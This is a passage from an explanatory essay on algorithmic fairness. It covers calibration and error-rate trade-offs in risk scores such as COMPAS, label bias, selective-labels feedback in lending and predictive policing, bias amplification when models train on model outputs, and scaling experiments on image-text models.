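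In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel use a bank like this to show that calibration gives little protection against discrimination. The strategy resembles redlining, the illegal American practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank that does this deliberately gives up profitable customers to discriminate, but an inexperienced team could do the same by overlooking a useful feature. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes the reverse strategy, which hides information about the favoured group. If white defendants are low-risk on average, a court could ignore whatever distinguishes the dangerous ones, give every white defendant the group's average score and detain none of them.

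Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that dropping a feature can improve predictions when the label is a poor proxy for the outcome of interest. In the bank example, where the labels are accurate, dropping income makes predictions worse. A calibration check uses the features and labels as given, so it would reveal neither effect.

### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could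 be correct, and that equal reliability made some disparity in error rates unavoidable in this case.

Her proof links the base rate p and the false positive rate (FPR) to the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). The PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag.

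The system correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the fraction of the group that the system flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p, the fraction without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor in the formula differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

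| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the two groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also labeled a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended as low risk.

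Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in each group for people who don't. Call the first average y and the second x. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the average score in a group equals its base rate:

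(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the model predicts everyone perfectly. If people who have the outcome score 70% on average in both groups, the equation gives average scores of 30% and 13% for those who don't, as in the table.

The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those exceptions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes a third exception for yes-or-no decisions, which is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some people. These results don't depend on how the scores are computed, so they apply to human judges as well as to algorithms. More data can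 reduce the conflict only by making predictions more accurate, and it can't remove it while the outcome remains partly unpredictable.

The base rates in these results are the recorded ones. In the clinic, the two groups' true rates of need are equal, so a score could meet all three conditions when checked against actual need. The recorded rates differ only because of label bias, but that difference means any imperfect calibrated score must fail at least one condition when checked against the records.

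Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal false positive rates are a poor sign of unfairness. Suppose police begin arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them all because they are unlikely to commit violent crimes. Courts needlessly detain the same number of Black defendants as before, but more Black defendants are now people who would not have committed a violent crime. The false positive rate for Black defendants therefore falls, although the new policy has arguably harmed them. Using different cut-offs to equalise the rates also has drawbacks. In Broward County, courts would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who posed the same risk, and violent crime might rise in Black neighbourhoods as a result. These are good reasons not to use the false positive rate to sum up how well a system treats a group, but they depend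 on accurate risk estimates, and label bias can make those estimates wrong.

### What calibration can coexist with

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Fairness and Calibration* that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score can equalise at most one measure of error across the groups. That measure can be the false positive rate, the false negative rate or a weighted sum of the two.

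Their method deliberately makes predictions worse for the group with the better ones. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative. Suppose group 1 has a base rate of 50%, and its members without the outcome have an average score of 20%. Group 2 has a base rate of 30%, and its members without the outcome average 13%. To raise that 13% to 20%, the method must replace the scores of about 42% of group 2's members with 30%. If the target were 30%, as in the earlier example, the method would have to replace every score in group 2, and the model would no longer distinguish between the group's members.

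Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can meet both requirements with fewer errors, as long as nobody can improve the original models. When they used their method to equalise false negatives between men and women in an income prediction task, the difference in false positives grew. On COMPAS, equalising false positives was impossible because it would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate. They suggest that practitioners may have to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Amsterdam faced a similar choice with its welfare-fraud model. The alternative to choosing is to improve the predictions for the group with more errors, using additional data or more informative features, which would reduce the difference without making anyone's predictions worse.

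### Calibration across many overlapping groups

Scores that are calibrated by race may be miscalibrated by sex. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives an example in which everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8 out of 10, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
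| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score matches the outcome rate for Black people and white people, for 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, and for every combination of race and age. But 92.5% of the men have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated in a large collection of overlapping groups at once. These might include every group that a simple rule can define, such as "women under 30 with no previous arrests". Liu and colleagues credit Hébert-Johnson and others with an algorithm that achieves this while keeping prediction error low. In outline, the algorithm finds a group whose members' scores differ from their recorded outcomes, adjusts those scores, and repeats until no such group remains.

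The repetition is necessary because one correction can undo another. If the men in the table get a score of 92.5% and the women get 67.5%, the scores are right for each sex. But only 90% of the Black men have the outcome, compared with 95% of the white men, so among people with a score of 92.5% the scores are wrong by race. Further rounds would fix this. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process can't return to an earlier set of scores.

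Checking for multicalibration would reveal the error in the bank's district-based scores, provided the bank held income data and the collection included groups defined by income. Southern applicants with steady incomes would have a score of 20% but a default rate of 5%. More data helps here, because a team needs enough records from each small group to estimate its rate. Liu and colleagues show that in difficult cases a group's calibration error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records from that group.

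However, multicalibration can correct only the differences that the labels show. The clinic could split group B by age, sex, income and every other feature in its data, and make the scores match the records in each subgroup. But if staff had missed half the needs in every subgroup, every score would still be half what it should be.

### How little label error can reverse a finding

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, measured how much a calibration result depends on the labels. Their data used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. They supposed that the arrest records were complete for Black defendants but missed some white defendants who had reoffended, and asked how many missed cases it would take to change the result of a standard statistical test for calibration.

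COMPAS passes the test when reoffending is measured by recorded arrests. If as few as 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, it could fail, depending on their scores. If 7% had, it would fail whatever their scores. With a more flexible test, 20 undetected reoffenders were enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

A tool can also appear miscalibrated against arrest records when it is calibrated to actual reoffending. One tool built with Pennsylvania data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 3% of those offenders had reoffended without being arrested, the tool could have been calibrated, and recalibrating it to the arrest records would have introduced an error.

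These figures describe favourable arrangements of the missing cases, and Fogliato and colleagues accept that the most extreme arrangements are unlikely. But no one can rule them out from the records alone, and differences of a few percent are plausible for some offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

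The researchers also tested the idea that unequal error rates merely reflect unequal reoffending. They assumed that enough white defendants had reoffended without being detected to make the two groups' true rates equal. For most of the possible ways to divide those undetected cases between high and low scores, the error rates differed even more than in the records. An existing score can therefore still fail some of the conditions when base rates are equal, even though equal base rates make it possible for a score to satisfy them all.

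Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favour using the most accurate risk estimates, call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They advise predicting an outcome that people record more evenly. For example, the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches what victims report, so arrests for violent crimes are probably a better label than all arrests.

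### When the form of the label bias is known

Under certain assumptions, fairness rules can recover what the labels should have been, as well as redistribute errors. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal rates of a favourable outcome in each group. They also assume that whoever assigned the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, so the labels are as close to the truth as a certain amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

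When the condition is equal rates, the bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group, so reweighting can reverse it. In group B, the true odds of needing care are 20 to 80, or 0.25, while the recorded odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The true odds are 2.25 times as large. Out of 1,000 records, the 100 that show a need should therefore count as 225. Together with the 900 that show none, that gives 225 out of 1,125, or 20%, which is the true rate. The team doesn't have to know the factor in advance, because the algorithm trains a model, compares its predictions for the two groups, changes the weights and retrains until the predicted rates match.

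Jiang and Nachum prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained with the right weights approaches the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. More data helps with label bias in this case because the weights have removed the systematic part of the error.

They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They picked 20% of the training images at random and labelled them all "2", then gave the algorithm the constraint that only 10% of digits should be 2s. A model trained on the false labels identified 88.2% of test images correctly. Reweighting raised that to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved by a model trained on the true labels.

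The algorithm in the digit test was supplied with a correct fact about the true labels, which is hard to obtain in most applications. In the clinic, an algorithm that assumed equal need would estimate 20% for group B even if the true figure were 40%, because the records would look the same in both cases.

The form of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose that a quarter of B's members have a 65% chance of needing care and the rest have a 5% chance, which averages 20%. Staff miss half of all needs, so the records show 32.5% and 2.5%. Halving the probabilities does not change everyone's odds by the same factor. If the algorithm raises the weights until the average is 20%, the scores become about 59% and 7%. The group's average is then right, but the sickest patients' scores are still too low. A team that knew staff missed exactly half the needs could double B's scores and get everyone's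 probability right. It could learn this by examining a random sample of B's members.

### Does fairness require calibration?

The argument for calibration starts with the person using the score. If a score of 8 out of 10 means an 80% risk for one race and a 60% risk for another, a judge who wants to be accurate has a reason to consider race when reading it. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as a serious danger. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom Hu quotes, argues that miscalibrated scores seem to treat people differently because of the group they belong to.

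Defenders of calibration also point out that other fairness measures can be violated when nobody has done anything unfair. In a case like Hedden's, people in two rooms are each about to toss a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and a scorer reads out the printed numbers. If the coins in one room favour heads more than those in the other, false positive rates will usually differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see whom the scorer has wronged. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, find this kind of thought experiment persuasive evidence that fairness does not always require equal error rates.

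The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe, but fairness also depends on what the decision-maker does. If innocent members of one group go to jail more often than innocent members of another, the system may be treating wrongful punishment of the first group as less serious, even if its scores are accurate.

Loi and Heitz argue that whether miscalibration is discriminatory depends on how people use the score. In their example, Ann and Bob choose films using a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy each one. The scores are calibrated for Ann but not for Bob, because the service is worse at predicting men's tastes. Bob will usually waste more evenings on bad films, even if the service makes the same proportion of false positives and false negatives for both sexes. For example, the films wrongly recommended to Bob might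 be ones he had a 10% chance of enjoying, while Ann had a 40% chance of enjoying hers. Loi and Heitz conclude that miscalibration discriminates against men in this case.

Another example is a judge who keeps prisoners rated "high-risk" in prison and releases those rated "low-risk". The ratings are not calibrated within each sex, but men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to stay in prison. If wrongful imprisonment is the only harm that counts, neither sex is worse off, so the miscalibration is not discriminatory.

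The judge example is less convincing than the film one. It covers only prisoners who would not reoffend. If the false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, and 50% of men and 30% of women would reoffend, the system wrongly imprisons 10% of all the men and 14% of all the women. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone would give a different result. The judge's two ratings also come from a more detailed score that is calibrated, so the example shows that a yes-or-no decision can be fair without calibration, but it doesn't show whether the underlying score can be fair without it.

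Hu disputes the claim, shared by many on both sides, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 in the table above. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to place her in, and nobody has shown that it is. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups, as multicalibration does, reduces the problem but does not remove it, because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it gets wrong.

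Hu considers the reply that calibration protects groups and was never meant to guarantee anything about individuals. This claim is more modest than the one about meaning, but it still gives a team a reason to act when it finds a large difference. If women with a score of 8 have the outcome 67.5% of the time, the score overstates their risk on average, whether or not "women" is the best group to place Emily in. Hu's argument is stronger against treating a passed calibration check as proof of fair treatment than against correcting a failed one, at least where the labels are accurate.

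## Models and simulations of systems that learn from their own decisions

The results so far concern a fixed set of records, but a system in daily use keeps producing new ones. Whether regular retraining corrects the system's mistakes depends on where the new records come from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies feedback loops, points out that retraining creates no loop if new records enter the data regardless of what the system decided. In many applications, though, the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome.

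### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it also arises with bail, because nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. Similarly, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model learned from past investigations.

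Suppose 85% of salaried applicants and 85% of self-employed applicants would repay a loan. The lender has made 20 loans to each group. By chance, 18 of the salaried borrowers repaid but only 15 of the self-employed. The lender accepts any group whose recorded repayment rate is at least 80%, and 200 people from each group apply every year. If exactly 85% of new borrowers repay, the records develop like this:

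| | Salaried borrowers who repaid | Self-employed borrowers who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| After year 1 | 188 of 220 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| After year 2 | 358 of 420 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| After year 3 | 528 of 620 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The lender now has 16 times as many records, and its estimate for salaried applicants is almost exactly right. But its estimate for self-employed applicants is still 10 points too low. The lender would not discover this by reviewing the new loans, because none went to self-employed people.

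The opposite mistake, approving a group that should be refused, would have been corrected quickly. Suppose only 75% of a third group would repay, but 17 of its first 20 borrowers did. The lender would make 200 more loans, 150 borrowers would repay, and the recorded rate would drop to 76%, below the cut-off. The lender can correct a wrong approval because it sees whether the borrowers repay, which it can't see for people it refuses. Small groups are most at risk of being wrongly refused. A group with a true rate of 85% has about a 17% chance of starting below the cut-off if the lender has 20 past loans, but only about a 2% chance if it has 200. The error begins as sampling variance, which more data would normally reduce, but the lender stops collecting data on a group that falls below the cut-off.

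Retraining can also make a small error much larger, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, and 90% of applicants are type A and 10% are type B. The model has one adjustable weight, and raising it raises type B's scores and lowers type A's. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best weight would be zero, which treats all applicants alike. But a lender that starts with a weight slightly above zero accepts only type B applicants and sees only their repayments, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum and type A's scores to their minimum.

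Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants, based on real credit scores. Reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as retraining on the latest accepted applicants alone. Lenders sometimes use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants, for example by extrapolation. This requires refused applicants to resemble accepted ones in ways the lender can't check. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail here, even when the records contain every relevant feature.

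### Simulations of predictive policing

Some American police departments have used software that predicts where crime will occur and directs patrols there. Officers record the offences they find on patrol, and the software bases its next predictions on those records. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined how this process could affect the policing of drug crime in Oakland, California.

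To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

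That result comes from the old records and involves no feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted difference between targeted and untargeted places grew larger than in a run without the extra crimes.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, that it used crime reports rather than arrests, and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the estimates placed their drug use. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an outside measure of it exists, and that their data included reports that led to no arrest. She added that the loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong. She is right, but the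 loop does depend on the 20%, which she and Isaac assumed and did not measure.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) turned the loop into a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, and the only police officer goes to the matching neighbourhood.
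2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, which happens at the neighbourhood's true crime rate, another ball of the same colour goes in.

If the two crime rates are equal, the final share of red balls is random and doesn't tend towards 50%. Its distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If old records supply 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the final share will typically be within about 5 points of 60%. If they supply 600 and 400, it will typically be within about 1.5 points, so a larger set of skewed records makes the false difference more likely to persist.

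If the crime rates differ at all, every patrol eventually goes to the neighbourhood with more crime. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn is evenly split. The chance that the next new ball is red is (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11), or 47.6%, below red's current share of 50%. This chance is also below red's share at any other split, so red's share tends towards zero.

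The proof shows where the process ends but not how fast it gets there, and in this example it is extremely slow. On average, each 1% growth in B's records comes with about 0.91% growth in A's. If A and B started with equal numbers of records, B's would have to multiply nearly 90 times before A's share of the total fell to 40%, and about 177,000 times before it fell to 25%. The drift is faster if the crime rates are further apart, or if the software discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland regions using an urn model that lost 1% of its balls a day. Based on the estimated crime rates, 57% of patrols should have gone to the busier region, but over 1,000 days the simulations converged on sending all of them there.

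Residents also report crimes, whether or not officers are nearby. If these reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the urn's equation gives the busier region about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. Complete runaway therefore happens only if the software learns only from what patrols find. However, this calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) names trust in public institutions and access to reporting as reasons they may not.

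A more detailed simulation gave more mixed results. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used real crime records to simulate 300 days in Baltimore under eight scenarios. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes occurred. Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, and in six with hot-spot policing based on the last month's crimes. Returning to hot-spot policing would therefore not have removed the feedback loop. PredPol also detected the most crime in seven scenarios. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they mostly shifted towards white ones.

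### What happens on real patrols

A simulation can show that a feedback loop follows from certain assumptions and which assumption matters most, but not that those assumptions hold for a real police force. The most important number in these simulations is how many crime records a patrol adds. None of them includes the possibility that patrols prevent crime.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the effect of patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, PredPol added two types of burglary to the crimes it used to produce its daily maps. The software kept calculating the old target areas without showing them to officers, which gave Jabri a comparison group with similar predicted risk. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas. Jabri found weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents.

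For serious crime, then, patrols reduced the number of recorded crimes in the places they visited, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac assumed. A system that assigned patrols based on these records would tend to move them elsewhere, while one based on traffic offences could keep sending them back to the same places. The drop in recorded serious crime doesn't make the patrols fair, because Jabri also found that they widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents.

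A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no such effect on arrests. Each day, officers received a map made by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had helped develop the algorithm, report in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. But the analysts may also have been biased, so similar results don't show that either map was fair. The trial used reported burglaries and car thefts, and Brantingham and colleagues are less optimistic about software that learns from arrests or from offences where police have more discretion. The trial also could not easily detect a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the algorithm and the analysts worked in the same districts and could draw on the same growing records.

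### Models that learn from other models' output

Feedback can also occur without any decision about whom to lend to or where to patrol. People post text and image labels that models have produced, and developers later collect them as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this amplifies bias. In each round of their procedure, people label m new examples, the latest model labels another k, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. Suppose that a model's output is never more than δ further from fair than its training data. The bias added to that of the original human-labelled data then never exceeds:

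(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it labels half, however many rounds follow. With no new human labels, m is zero and the formula gives no limit. The proof also requires that δ not increase as the dataset grows.

The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses an answer. Suppose two-thirds of a set of photographs show nurses, one-third show doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse and be right 67% of the time. If it instead picks labels at random in the original proportions, it will preserve the mix but be right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). In ambiguous cases like this, the more accurate rule amplifies the bias.

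Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly fit the theory. In a set of pictures where half showed dogs, the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80% of new labels. They also used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was already 20 points. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, and it still reached 95% when human annotators supplied half of the new labels. For activities that began with mostly men, the share labelled as men rose.

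The output of GPT-2, an early language model, became only slightly more repetitive when the model sampled from likely continuations. When it instead searched for the single most likely continuation, the number of quotation marks per text, which the study used to measure repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the estimated limit. Toxic output did not increase with either method.

Generated images had less consistent effects. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 0% and 100% of the real images in two training sets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and trained new models on each mixture. The table shows, for two captioning models, how much easier it was to guess a person's gender or skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones, after removing words that state it directly. Higher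 numbers mean more added bias.

| Share of generated images | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, skin tone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| ClipCap, gender | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, skin tone | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, gender | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Only the first row shows a roughly steady rise. In a separate test of image search, the accuracy gap between age groups widened as the share of generated images grew, while the gap between men and women narrowed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real images were already about as skewed as the generated ones, and that Stable Diffusion's blurred faces hid people's gender. Better generators would remove the second effect. The experiment covered only one generation of models, and the generator worked from the original captions,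 so the results could not show what happens when successive models train on the output of earlier ones.

### What breaks a loop, and what it costs

One remedy is random exploration. The lender could approve a random 10% of the self-employed applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would make 20 such loans in the first year, and about 17 borrowers would repay. The lender would then have seen 32 of 40 loans to the group repaid, or exactly 80%, and would start accepting the whole group. But if only half the group were able to repay, about 10 of the 20 would default, which would harm those borrowers as well as the lender. Two applicants with identical records could also get different decisions. Random decisions are even harder to justify when they determine who stays in jail.

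*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a way to limit the losses. The lender uses its model for kinds of applicant whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and approves some of the others to learn whether they repay, while keeping the expected share of bad loans below a fixed cap each year. Keswani and colleagues prove that the model's decisions approach those of the best model that respects the cap. An earlier proposal was to approve everyone at first and learn from the results, but they doubt that a bank would accept such large early losses. In their tests on income and credit data, exploration reduced overall returns only slightly.

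Another remedy is to collect outcomes independently of the system, as the Oakland researchers did with the drug survey. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (a 2026 paper) applies this idea to AI systems in which one component decides which proposed actions another carries out. A rejected action has no outcome, so a score that is wrongly low may never change. The paper recommends testing rejected actions at a known rate that doesn't depend on their scores. Such checks take time and money, and for some outcomes they are impossible without exploration. A hospital can test a random sample of patients whom its model rated low-risk, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

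A third remedy is to give less weight to records that were more likely to be observed. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, officers will find nine times as many crimes in A even if the crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Ninety visits to A then count as nine, and so do ten visits to B. In simulations, this filter brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct split without any change to PredPol's software. But 100 visits yield only 18 visits' worth of data, and PredPol's predictions remained noisy. Giving B's records nine times the weight of A's would keep all the data, but the unequal weights would make the estimate less stable. Neither version corrects for residents who report less crime or officers who overlook it.

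Weighting can't help a lender that applies a fixed cut-off, because the lender has no outcomes to weight for applicants below the cut-off. This may be why one standard estimator performed very badly in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation. Their own method, which assumes the worst about refused applicants within plausible limits, came close to the results of a model with access to every outcome. To set those limits, a lender must know how sharply repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. A lender that has always applied a fixed cut-off can't learn this from its existing loans, so in one test the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

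## Training experiments that enlarge the data or the model

The most direct way to find out whether more data reduces bias is to train the same model on different amounts of data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did this with image-text models, which learn to match pictures with descriptions. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, they compared training sets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples.

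An image-text model contains two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, someone writes a few candidate labels, and the model picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. It always picks one, even if none fits.

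Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web. They removed harmful images and personal information, but did not filter by quality or language. They drew two smaller sets at random from the full set, so the three sets differed in the number of distinct examples but had about the same share of each language, country and stereotype. To keep the amount of computation equal across the sets, every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model trained on the smallest set processed each example about 100 times. The team ran the experiment with models of three sizes, the largest with about 600 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

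### What a hundred times more data changed

The table shows the results for the largest model.

| | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Correct country for household photographs | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Correct Telugu caption for a picture | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Correct Maori caption for a picture | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
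| "Male" chosen over "female" for a random image | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy gap between richest and poorest homes | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| Accuracy gap between best and worst world region | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion examples made no significant difference on ImageNet and other standard tests, which mostly reflect Western content, but it did help with less common content. In one test, the models were given ten labelled examples per country and then had to name the country where a household object was photographed. The medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and the other two models gained 3.7 and 5.4 points. Performance also improved more in rare languages than in common ones. The largest model could hardly use Telugu, an Indian language that accounts for 0.036% of the web pages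 in the data, until it had 10 billion examples. Even 100 billion examples were too few for Maori, which accounts for only 0.001% of the pages.

Training longer on the same examples would not have had the same effect. Wang and colleagues fitted the kind of curve used in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, in which error falls towards a constant. They estimated that with unlimited further training, the largest model's error at naming countries would level off at 56.4% with 10 billion distinct examples and at 52.5% with 100 billion.

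The models' gender bias did not improve with more data. When the researchers offered only the labels "male" and "female" for random ImageNet pictures, all nine models chose "male" for 83% to 88% of them. With more data, the figure rose slightly for the smallest model and fell slightly for the medium-sized one. Most ImageNet pictures show animals and objects, so neither label describes them well, and an unbiased model would have no reason to choose "male" so often. The researchers also showed the models photographs of men's and women's faces and offered pairs of occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager" or "nurse" and "doctor". The link between gender and occupation was no weaker with 100 billion examples than with 10 billion.

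Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduced performance gaps. Their figures support this for world regions, where the gap shrank at all three model sizes between 10 and 100 billion examples, though by at most 1.2 points, but hardly support it for income. Over the same range, the gap between objects from the richest and poorest homes shrank by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest models and grew by 0.6 points for the medium-sized one. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs. The largest model with the most data still recognised only 34% of objects from the poorest homes, compared with 66% from the richest.

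### Choosing examples instead of adding them

The same team tested two ways of changing which examples a model is trained on. One was quality filtering, which developers commonly use to discard images whose text doesn't describe them. They used CLIP, an earlier image-text model from OpenAI, to select the 5 billion English pairs whose image and text matched best. They compared a model trained on those pairs with one trained on 5 billion English pairs chosen at random.

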